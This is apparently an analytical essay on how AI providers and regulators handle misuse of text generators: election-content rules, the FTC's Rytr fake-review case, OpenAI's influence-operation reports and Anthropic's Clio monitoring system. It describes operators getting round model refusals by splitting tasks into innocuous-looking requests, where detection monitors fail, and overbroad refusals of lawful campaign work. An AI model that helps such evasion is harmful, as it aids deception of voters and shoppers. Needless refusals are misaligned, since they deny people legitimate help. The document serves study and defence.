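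Anthropic's tests now count requests for campaign content as legitimate. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a set of 600 prompts, half of them legitimate and half harmful, such as requests for election misinformation. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which amounts to about one mistake. In longer simulated conversations about covert influence operations, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

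These scores are much better than the Post's tests would suggest for ChatGPT, but the two companies were attempting different tasks. Anthropic's models only had to separate campaign content from deception, and requests for misinformation are often easy to recognize. A campaign email with a false endorsement may not be, because if the sender supplies the quotation and presents it as real, the model has no way to check with the supposed endorser.

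The sample is also fairly small for judging rare errors. Even with no mistakes on 300 legitimate requests, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%, which would mean many wrong refusals across a large service.

### A leaflet for a local ballot measure

Suppose a volunteer asks for a one-page leaflet urging a yes vote on a ballot measure that would raise property tax slightly to keep the town library open on Sundays. She plans to print 400 copies and put them through letterboxes herself.

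OpenAI's formal clause forbids the leaflet because it is campaign material. The help article's definition has two parts. The leaflet clearly meets one, since it advocates for a ballot measure. The other requires the material to be "scaled", and the article gives no number. Distributing 400 copies to strangers could count as scaled, but a single text that a volunteer requests once and delivers on foot could also count as the "human-directed work" that OpenAI wants to permit. Neither of OpenAI's lists of examples includes printed leaflets.

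Anthropic's rule is easier to apply here. The company treats campaign content as legitimate, and that includes an honest leaflet. The leaflet stops being legitimate if the volunteer invents support for the measure, and it may stop being legitimate if she tailors the text to particular voters.

| What the volunteer asks for | OpenAI | Anthropic | What one request shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A neutral explanation of the measure | Allowed | Allowed | The topic and the lack of advocacy |
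| Talking points for her to use on doorsteps | Allowed | Allowed | The advocacy and her stated purpose, but not whether it is true |
| One leaflet urging a yes vote | Unclear | Allowed | The advocacy, but not the number of copies |
| Separate leaflets for parents, pensioners and renters | Forbidden | Possibly forbidden as voter targeting | The advocacy and the audiences |
| A leaflet with a made-up quotation from the head librarian | Forbidden | Forbidden | The deception, but only if she asks the model to make up the quotation |

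The request for separate leaflets is the easiest violation of OpenAI's rule to detect, and it resembles the prompts that ChatGPT answered in 2023 and in the summer of 2026. The false quotation in the table could probably do more damage, but a classifier may have no evidence that it is false.

### The argument over banning a topic

A topic ban is attractive mainly because the provider can enforce it without proving what anyone intended. The provider only has to read the text to identify advocacy, whereas a rule against deception requires it to establish that an endorsement is fake or a claim is false. It also never has to decide which side of a political dispute is telling the truth.

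But a ban is this simple only if it has no exceptions, and OpenAI has moved away from that in practice. Once a company allows speeches and forbids mass emails, it needs to know how the text will be used. Even a strict ban requires a line between advocacy and explanation, and most people who discuss elections with a chatbot want explanation. When Anthropic studied conversations on Claude.ai before the 2024 US election, fewer than 1% touched on elections. About two-thirds of those asked for analysis or explanation of political systems, policies and events, and only a small proportion of election conversations broke the rules.

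OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Recent research gives some support for caution about persuasion. The researcher David Rand told Scientific American that a chatbot became more persuasive the more factual claims it made, and that it started making claims up when it ran out of accurate ones. This is a good reason to restrict chatbots that argue with voters, but a weaker reason to stop a volunteer from getting help with a leaflet, which she can read and correct before she prints it.

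The strict version of the ban blocks lawful speech that elections depend on. It also hurts small campaigns most, because a town council candidate, unlike a national party, often can't afford writers. OpenAI can reply that its definition still allows such a candidate plenty of help, including with speeches, translation and compliance paperwork. Wilson complains that the resulting line looks arbitrary. A campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early childhood education, but not to write a social media post promoting that policy.

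Campaigns can also use other providers. OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) describes platforms that train bots to sound like a candidate and hold personalised text conversations with thousands of voters at once. The head of one such platform, Akillion, which lets customers run their own language models, said many of its clients were running for office. One provider's ban therefore keeps that provider out of AI campaigning more than it reduces such campaigning overall. That may be enough for OpenAI, since Malfacini said in 2023 that the company did not want to "wade into those waters".

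Uneven enforcement could also look partisan. By April 2026 Republican campaigns were using AI much more than Democratic ones, and the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Even a neutral ban would therefore block more Republican requests. The inconsistency in the Post's tests followed no obvious party line. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote for both Trump and Biden, and in 2026 it gave different answers to the same prompt. But a campaign that gets a refusal sees only its own case, and may suspect that its opponents are getting their requests accepted.

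A company that bans only deceptive campaign text can still be accused of bias, because it must decide which political claims are false. Whether it bans all campaign text or only deceptive text, a provider could answer that charge by publishing how often it refuses matching requests from opposing campaigns. Anthropic publishes a related test of whether Claude engages equally well with views from across the political spectrum, on which Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. However, that test compares the quality of the answers, not how often the company's classifiers stop a campaign's work.

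## Rytr, the review writer, and the US Federal Trade Commission

A fake review does harm only once someone posts it. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, and in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, tried to hold the company responsible for that later step. The FTC settled with Rytr that December but cancelled the settlement a year later, after the commission's membership had changed.

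### What the review tool wrote

Rytr offered 43 "use cases", such as emails, blogs and story plots, and in April 2021 it added one called "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the user picked a language and a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", typed a name, a title or a few keywords, and received up to three versions of a review to copy. Subscribers could generate unlimited text in every use case for $29 a month. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023.

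Rytr made up details that users had not supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr wrote a review by a happy owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and Rytr wrote a review by a roofer who had used the company for more than two years.

Neither review contains anything that a moderation classifier looks for, and a dog owner could honestly post the first one if it fit her dog. But Rytr's tool invented details instead of just polishing what a customer had to say, so even an honest user would get a review that was probably false until she corrected it. The FTC relied heavily on this point, arguing that the reviews "would almost certainly be false" for users who copied and published them.

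### The complaint and the settlement

The FTC published its complaint on 25 September 2024, together with a proposed settlement. It accused Rytr of breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act in two ways. The first charge was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a doctrine that makes a company liable for giving others the means to mislead the public. The second was that the service was unfair, which under the Act means that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the service's benefits did not outweigh. The FTC argued that shoppers couldn't tell Rytr's reviews from real ones, that honest businesses would lose sales, and that the tool had little or no legitimate use.

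Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It had already stopped offering the feature (Holyoak, 2024, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*). After a public comment period, the commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two, and the FTC finalized its *Decision and Order* on 16 December 2024. The order barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating customer reviews or testimonials.

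The order banned Rytr's review writer but let the company keep selling its other writing tools. Because the ban covered the whole product, nobody had to decide whether a particular review was fake. The order did not require Rytr to detect fake reviews or to limit how much anyone could write.

### What Rytr could have noticed

The FTC also had figures from Rytr's records. Since the review tool launched, 630 subscribers had generated more than 100 reviews each. Of these subscribers, 114 had generated more than 1,000 each, and 24 more than 10,000. Together, the 630 subscribers had generated at least 380,000 reviews.

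Some individual accounts stood out even more:

- One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, or about one every 68 seconds, day and night.
- Another generated over 83,000 reviews for various packing and moving services.
- A third generated hundreds of reviews for garage door repair companies in 13 cities, from Beverly Hills to Paramus, and hundreds more for inputs such as "this garage door specialist".
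- A fourth signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

Rytr could have found the first two accounts without judging any reviews, by counting how often each account chose "Testimonial & Review" from the menu. To spot the garage door account, it would also have needed to check the business names, since one person is unlikely to need garage doors repaired in 13 cities. For the last account, it could have compared the email address with the name of the business under review. Each of these checks is a very basic aggregate monitor.

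There were also few enough accounts for people to examine. At ten minutes per account, one reviewer could check the top 24 in four hours and all 630 in 105 hours. The complaint does not establish whether Rytr ever did this. Holyoak pointed out that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr tracked or knew how its customers used their drafts.

### Honest customers with large volumes

A high total of reviews is weaker evidence of misuse than it appears. Holyoak objected that the FTC generally had not specified how long subscribers took to generate their reviews. Over three years, 100 reviews is fewer than three a month, and 10,000 is about nine a day. Because the tool could return three versions at a time, nine reviews a day might mean only three requests. Holyoak also noted that some heavy users may have been generating many emails or blog posts as well, with reviews a minor part of their use.

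Several kinds of legitimate customer could also generate thousands of reviews:

- A marketing agency might interview its clients' customers and turn their answers into testimonials for those customers to approve.
- An online shop might send all its buyers' requests for help with reviews through one account.
- A web design firm might fill unfinished pages with placeholder testimonials.
- Researchers building a detector of fake reviews might need many thousands of examples, none of which they would ever post.

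What users type into the tool is better evidence than a count, because the agency and a review mill both write steadily for many businesses. The agency should have different facts from each customer, whereas an input like "this garage door repair company" contains none. A lack of facts still doesn't prove misuse, since many honest people type as little as they can.

The account with the business email is especially hard to judge because the owner may have been tidying up real feedback or praising his own firm. Knowing how many customers the firm had would help, since a firm that serves 200 people a year has no honest need for 3,000 reviews, but Rytr may not have had that information.

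High volume therefore usually justifies asking a customer for an explanation, but not closing the account without one. The handbag account is the most suspicious of the four because of its pace and because the word "replica" suggests the goods were counterfeit. Of the honest customers above, probably only the researchers would need so many reviews of such products in a month.

FTC staff guidance for businesses that pay a third party to collect reviews similarly lists "an unusually large number of reviews" within a very short period as a sign that the reviews are likely fake. A business that sees this sign may have to investigate. Unlike Rytr, which had only the drafts, such a business can see the published reviews and knows how it obtained them.

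### Whether the toolmaker is liable

The argument for holding Rytr liable starts from the fact that it sold a feature built for writing reviews, not just a general text generator that some customers used for them. The feature invented a customer's experience from a couple of words, and top-tier subscribers could generate as many reviews as they wanted. Invented details are far more useful to someone with no real experience to describe than to someone who has one. The FTC's majority concluded that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Shoppers cannot protect themselves against reviews that look real, which makes acting against the supplier more attractive.

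There are precedents for this. In *Winsted Hosiery* (1922), the Supreme Court held a clothing maker responsible for falsely labelling its goods as wool, even though the shops that bought the goods knew the truth, because the labels still deceived shoppers. The FTC later acted against makers of punch boards, which are lottery games that retailers used in illegal marketing schemes.

Andrew Ferguson, the other commissioner who voted against the settlement, thought these precedents did not apply. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he argued that a false label is deceptive in itself and that a punch board had no use outside the illegal scheme, whereas a consumer could use Rytr to draft an honest review. He compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court found lawful in 1984 because it had substantial legitimate uses, even though people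 could use it to infringe copyright. If a possible bad use were enough, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too. He also warned that punishing a company for a product that helps people write threatens free speech.

Ferguson accepted that a supplier is liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive. His example was *Waltham Watch* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a firm that it knew was misleading buyers. He also said he might have supported the complaint if the review tool really had no legitimate use.

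Holyoak focused on harm and benefit. She pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the drafts, and she thought that invented details could help honest reviewers. A dog owner whose draft says the shampoo reduced shedding may remember that her dog has been shedding more, and write a more informative review.

The dissenters are right that the evidence has a large gap. The FTC showed that subscribers had generated huge numbers of reviews, but not that shoppers saw any of those reviews. The agency had the text of at least some drafts and could have searched review sites for matches. The complaint mentions no such search.

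The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't invent details such as two years of experience with a roofing company, and its maker has no record of what each buyer writes. Holyoak's description of a drafting aid fits a user with one dog much better than a user who generated 83,000 reviews of moving companies. She conceded in a footnote that several of the high-volume examples "seem likely to have been fake if used". A narrower case, based on what Rytr knew or should have known about a few accounts, would have answered many of the dissenters' objections, but the FTC did not bring one.

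### Why the FTC reversed itself

On 22 December 2025, with Rytr's consent, the FTC cancelled the settlement by two votes to none. The votes came from Ferguson, by then the chairman, and Mark Meador. Both were Republicans, and they were the only sitting members of the five-seat commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr decision was the first time the agency had acted on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

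The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites no new facts about Rytr. The two commissioners found that the original complaint did not describe a violation of the law, and their reasons closely follow the two dissents. On the first charge, they said the volume figures were the closest the complaint came to showing that Rytr knew about deception. But the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were using the reviews illegally, or that anyone had published them. On the second charge, they found no adequate account of consumer injury, and said the complaint's own description of a quick and easy writing tool contradicted the claim that it had almost no legitimate use. They concluded that an order not based on a violation protected nobody and burdened AI companies.

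Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said in the *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) that the decision "puts tech company profits over people".

Despite the reversal, the commissioners repeated that a supplier can be liable if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. If Rytr had matched the handbag drafts to reviews on a shopping site and kept serving the account, its legal position would have been much weaker.

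A test based on knowledge may also discourage companies from examining their records, since what they find could make them liable. The words "reason to know" limit this problem, because a company that refuses to look may still be liable. But the commissioners did not say how many reviews, or what other signs, would give a company reason to know.

### The rule against fake reviews

The reversal left the FTC's separate rule on fake reviews in force. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024, and it covers AI-generated reviews. A review breaks the rule if it materially misrepresents that the reviewer exists, that they used the product, or what happened when they did. The rule treats the people around a fake review differently:

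| Who | Position under the rule |
| --- | --- |
| A business that writes, creates or sells a fake review, including an agency or review broker | Liable |
| A business that buys fake reviews of itself or its products | Liable if it knew or should have known they were fake |
| A website that merely hosts reviews | Not liable, and has no duty to investigate them |
| An ordinary consumer | Not liable for what the review says |
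| The maker of a text generator | No specific provision |

The seller of restaurant reviews in the opening example would therefore be liable, and the restaurant could be too. It is less clear whether a toolmaker could ever count as having "created" a fake review. The rule defines a consumer review as one that a real or supposed consumer has submitted and a website has published, so an unpublished draft does not qualify. In practice, the rule applies mainly to businesses that produce, sell or buy reviews for publication.

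The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) states that courts can impose civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. These penalties require actual or fairly implied knowledge that the conduct was illegal. Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) reports that the FTC sent such warning letters to ten unnamed companies on the day it cancelled the Rytr settlement.

Later cases were also against businesses that benefit from the reviews. The FTC settled with TruHeight, which sold supplements supposed to make children taller. The allegations included rewarding customers for five-star reviews and having employees post fake ones, according to the National Law Review. On 11 May 2026 the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as local repair companies across the country but employed no technicians. Inside Privacy reports that the owner, employees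 and their relatives allegedly wrote positive reviews of the invented companies, and that the business bought more. The governments could base that case on published reviews and on a business that did not do what the reviews described, neither of which appears in a request to a text generator.

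## Influence campaigns and phishing built from ordinary writing requests

In the fake review cases, the best evidence came from published reviews rather than drafts. OpenAI's investigators also look for text after publication. Since February 2024, the company has issued reports on people it banned for using its models in covert propaganda, fraud and hacking, and many of these reports trace a model's text to where someone posted it.

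By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 such networks. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company wrote that "a meaningful share" of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. OpenAI says it focuses on patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions to avoid disrupting ordinary users' work.

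OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine sends much the same text as a scammer who wants the message translated. A classifier based only on scam language could therefore easily flag more potential victims than scammers.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the reach of most influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published with the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he became an investigator at OpenAI. It has six categories:

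| Category | How far the operation spread |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | One platform, without leaving the community where it began |
| 2 | Several platforms, or several communities on one platform, but not both |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplified it |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence |

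The scale rates a whole operation, so a high category doesn't mean that AI-written text caused the spread. It also doesn't measure whether anyone believed the message.

### Comments ordered in bulk

OpenAI's *Corrupt Comment* (2024) describes an operation of the same name that OpenAI disrupted that year. Its operators used OpenAI's API to request short English comments criticising the Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Fake accounts on X posted the comments as replies to the foundation's members, often under posts in Russian. Most of these accounts had no followers, and nobody replied to them.

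OpenAI saw no sign that the operators had shown the model the posts they were replying to. A single request therefore asked for criticism of a political organisation without revealing where the text would go. A columnist or a disappointed donor might ask for the same thing. OpenAI mentions no refusals. It described the output as "theme and variations", meaning many different posts with the same message. This pattern is much easier to see in an account's history than in any one comment. OpenAI did not disclose what first drew its attention to the account. It found the comments only on X, where they had almost no audience, which fits Category 1.

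OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes a larger operation from China. Its operators asked ChatGPT for dozens of Chinese-language comments criticising a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. Each comment could have come from a player who disliked the game, but the operators then asked ChatGPT for a long article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash. They also requested both praise and criticism of the closure of the US Agency for International Development. OpenAI again mentions no refusals.

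OpenAI found many of the comments on TikTok and X. Typically one account posted something and several others replied, and in some threads ChatGPT had written every visible comment. The operators also had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the operation. Two of their TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and tweets by the main account typically got about 10,000 views each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3, assuming those figures were authentic, and said it would lower the rating if most of the likes and views also turned out to be fake.

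### The status reports of a Chinese police campaign

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. The plan had six parts, including negative comments, accusations of far-right sympathies and complaints from supposed foreign residents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the model refused to advise on the plan and the user paused.

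At the end of the month the same user asked the model to polish a status report. The report described a campaign against Takaichi that was already under way and covered most of the topics in the plan. The campaign had apparently gone ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

Polishing a status report is a common office task, but this report described a covert campaign against a named politician, so a classifier that read it might well have flagged it. However, a journalist, a social platform's moderator or a member of OpenAI's own investigations team could also ask for help with a text about the same campaign. A report written from the point of view of the people running the campaign is stronger evidence of misuse than the topic alone, and the refused request from two weeks earlier strengthens it further. In this case, an aggregate monitor would have needed to combine only two requests.

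OpenAI could check part of the report because it named the campaign's hashtags. From late October, investigators found small numbers of posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv using one that translates as "right-wing symbiont". The hashtag appeared with cartoons about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and about US tariffs. In November, a more idiomatic Japanese version appeared with the same cartoons, and one YouTube channel used both versions. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so a search for sentences written by ChatGPT would have found nothing.

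The Takaichi report was one of several. The user regularly asked ChatGPT to edit updates on what they called "cyber special operations" against Chinese dissidents and foreign politicians. One document claimed that 300 operators worked in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user also claimed that the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can run on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, much of the campaign's text never passed through OpenAI's systems, so its classifiers could not have examined it.

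Investigators looked for traces of the older operations too, and found several that fit:

- The user described a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase formed the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence network.
- The user described a false announcement that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such rumours in October 2023.
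- The user described fake accounts in dissidents' names on the social network Bluesky. Investigators found five that impersonated one dissident, all created on the same day.

These matches make the user's account much more believable, but they do not prove who was responsible. Employees also have reasons to exaggerate when they write to their superiors, and OpenAI says it cannot prove or disprove every claim. But at least one figure was unflattering. In one update, the user recorded that a unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

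The posts about Takaichi did no better. No video on the YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108. OpenAI took the harassment of dissidents more seriously, because the user claimed that some dissidents had become less active or given up. OpenAI did not place this case on the Breakout Scale, which would have been a poor fit because a campaign that frightens one critic into silence has succeeded without reaching any audience.

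If OpenAI had closed the account when the model refused to help with the plan, it would not have seen the status report on the Takaichi campaign. Helping with the reports probably did little for the campaign, but OpenAI learned a great deal from them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it left the account open on purpose or discovered the requests later. Either way, a refused request can be a useful lead for investigators, and a provider that only records the refusal may miss what the user does next.

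### Comments about electricity bills and tariffs

Two groups of accounts, probably in China, asked a text generator to write comments on American technology policy. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the groups "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs."

The people behind Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. They asked for short comments and comic strips arguing that data centres raise ordinary families' electricity bills. They based some of these on a regional American newspaper's reporting on electricity prices. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results alongside links to real news stories.

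An American annoyed about her own bill could ask for the same comic strip, and her argument might be correct. The deception was that the operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", because the harm was visible in the request. It did perform harmless-looking clerical work for the group, such as extracting usernames and formatting data for worksheets. But the operators also had ChatGPT edit work reports that described their objectives on social media.

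The users behind Tech and Tariffs wanted comments and cartoons that criticised US trade policy, and specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not China's leader. They often asked for a set number of short comments in a colloquial tone. A single-request classifier could detect this, as it could a request for forty reviews at once, but a company's marketing team might ask for the same thing. One user gave a more specific clue by describing the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

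The same group asked the model to propose a system for monitoring public opinion online. The model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it for surveillance.

OpenAI rated Tech and Tariffs as Category 1. It gave Data Center Bandwagon no separate rating, and found little authentic engagement with either campaign.

### A research centre and seven invented journalists

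The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) reached further. One, Dark Clark, was Russian and targeted Latin America. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But they requested some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

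The internal reports described a "Social Research Center" that the operators appeared to run through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The centre employed real researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was their own work. A detector of AI-written propaganda would have flagged little of it, because the deception was about who paid for the research.

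In one report, the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian news report of one such event. A Polish article about the event prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from the country. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. But the press coverage links ChatGPT to the internal report on this episode, not to the message sent to schools. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

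In Bogus Bylines, Iranian operators asked ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran and to draft emails offering them to editors. They used seven invented authors. One of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had a column in a small Florida newspaper, according to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026). OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. NPR, citing NBC News, reported that the London-based Middle East Monitor alone had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

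Freelance journalists make the same requests every week. A pitch to an editor doesn't show that its author is invented. Neither NPR nor Antoniuk mentions a refusal. A customer who edits articles for seven authors is more unusual, but a translation agency or an opinion editor would do that too. The editors who received the pitches were better placed to check, since they could have asked for a video call.

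The operators also requested batches of social media comments, which drew little response. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the articles as Category 4 and the comments as Category 2. The same people used the same model for both, so the difference probably came from the outlets that accepted the articles.

### Polite emails to academics

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that phishing emails can also read like ordinary correspondence. In October 2025, OpenAI described a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, among other things. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks.

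The users typically requested a short, formal and polite email from a supposed academic, company employee or conference organiser. Then they asked for small changes, such as a different tone, regional wording, or a mention of a particular institution. A doctoral student writing to a professor in her second language would want the same help. OpenAI says its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, but these requests were not openly malicious. The users did leave implausible contact details in the signatures, but this is weak evidence at best because many honest drafts contain placeholders.

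Much better evidence came from outside the text. In at least one case, a user had reportedly registered for ChatGPT with an email address that had also sent phishing messages. The activity also overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were tracking. As evidence of phishing, an address with a known history of it has a very high likelihood ratio, compared with a ratio close to 1 for a polite email to a professor.

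Without such a link, the evidence of misuse is much weaker. The February 2026 report describes accounts that drafted invitations from a supposed consulting firm to US state officials and policy analysts, offering paid advisory work. OpenAI suspected an attempt to recruit them for a foreign intelligence service, mainly because of the firm's apparently fake identity and the way the emails tried to win people over. It conceded that the requests sometimes resembled plausible recruitment messages. It could not determine whether anyone had sent them, because private emails, unlike tweets, leave no searchable public copy.

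### How investigators connect a draft to its use

When operators publish their text, OpenAI can compare it with its models' output. If it matches, investigators can see which account posted it and when, and the account's age, followers and other posts may show whether the account is fake. In Fish Food, a Russian operation described in the February 2026 report, one user requested seven tweets in a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

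That is strong evidence of coordination, but a match alone shows only that somebody used the text. A public relations agency's drafts also appear under its clients' names, so OpenAI needs further evidence that the people behind the accounts were hiding their identities.

The table below shows what connected each case to activity elsewhere, and what the users revealed about themselves.

| Case | Evidence outside the model | What users revealed to the model |
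| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupt Comment | Matching comments on X | Nothing reported |
| Sneer Review | Matching comments on TikTok, X and other sites | A performance review |
| Campaign against Takaichi | Matching hashtags, but no text from OpenAI's models | The refused plan and status reports |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Matching posts on X | Work reports |
| Tech and Tariffs | Matching posts on X | Work reports and the term "water army" |
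| Dark Clark | News stories that fit the internal reports | Internal reports |
| Bogus Bylines | Almost 100 published articles | Internal reports |
| Emails to academics | A reused email address and security companies' reports | Nothing reported |

Outside evidence helped in all eight cases. In six, the users also asked for help with documents about their own work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, as many people do, and that "it helped get them caught".

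Other companies sometimes supply evidence that an investigation lacks. The investigation of No Bell, a probably Russian operation aimed at Africa, began with a lead from Meta, according to OpenAI. A report by Anthropic let OpenAI link an operation Anthropic had disrupted to one OpenAI had exposed the year before. "Michael Harrison", one of the names in Bogus Bylines, had already surfaced when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign in March 2026, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

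A small amount of AI-written text can also expose a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with social media posts promoting a supposed expert community, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the institute's website, but investigators found that 34 of the 36 they sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. The site also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, which reported that none of them had heard of the institute. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3.

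### How much the caught operations can show

OpenAI's reports describe only operations that it caught, so they give no estimate of recall, the share of all operations that it caught. The company had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, or about one a month. That would be 75% of the total if there were 40 operations, but 1% if there were 3,000, and the reports don't indicate which total is closer.

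The operations that were caught are probably not typical either. An operator who asks ChatGPT to edit a performance review of a propaganda campaign is much easier to catch than one who only requests comments. Internal documents may therefore be more common in these cases than among operators in general.

The reports also lack a false positive rate. OpenAI does not publish how many innocent customers it investigated or banned in the same period. It usually doesn't explain what first made it look at an account either, presumably because that would help other operators. So readers can't tell whether a classifier, a human analyst or a tip led to the detection.

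OpenAI also has an interest in how these operations are portrayed. The June 2026 report was about critics of American data centres, which OpenAI needs, and about a network that spread false claims of a ChatGPT data leak. That interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and anyone can look up many of the posts and articles. But outsiders cannot inspect the requests, and for most of these operations OpenAI is the only source on what users asked for.

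The evidence on reach is better, and it suggests that good writing rarely makes an operation successful by itself. Of the six Fish Food tweets that investigators found, the most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce more text and better translations but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution.

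Linvill gives AI more credit in the case of Bogus Bylines. He told NPR that AI produced language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. If he is right, better writing can help solve the distribution problem, at least where an editor decides what gets published.

This evidence doesn't show whether the material changed people's opinions. Linvill's comments concern publication, and OpenAI counts views, followers and press coverage. Measuring persuasion would require comparing people who saw the material with similar people who did not, and OpenAI's reports contain no such comparison. Rand's findings on persuasive chatbots don't settle the question either, because a chatbot can answer a reader's objections, while a comment under a post is usually one sentence with no follow-up.

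## Anthropic's search for patterns across conversations

In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to produce search-engine spam, which is text meant mainly to raise a website's search ranking. The accounts used similar prompts and asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the usage policy, according to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), but the policy also forbids coordinated abuse, and the company removed the accounts.

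Many honest website owners ask for search keywords. "Generating keywords for your blog? That's fine," Miles McCain of Anthropic said in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*. He said it becomes a problem only when someone does it abusively, for free, across a large number of accounts.

OpenAI's investigators usually had a published post or an outside report to compare with a draft, whereas Anthropic found the spam network in its own records. It used Clio, a system that groups conversations by topic so that people can decide which groups look odd. Anthropic already had spam classifiers and a list of words that spammers often use, but such tools detect signs that somebody has thought of in advance.

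### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Clio*, a research paper whose title is short for "Claude insights and observations". Suppose that one user asks for thirty keywords for a website that sells garden sheds. The 2024 version of Clio would process the conversation in four steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants and which language they are using. Here it might write that the user asked for search keywords for a shop selling garden sheds. Clio can also record simple facts, such as the number of messages, without a model.
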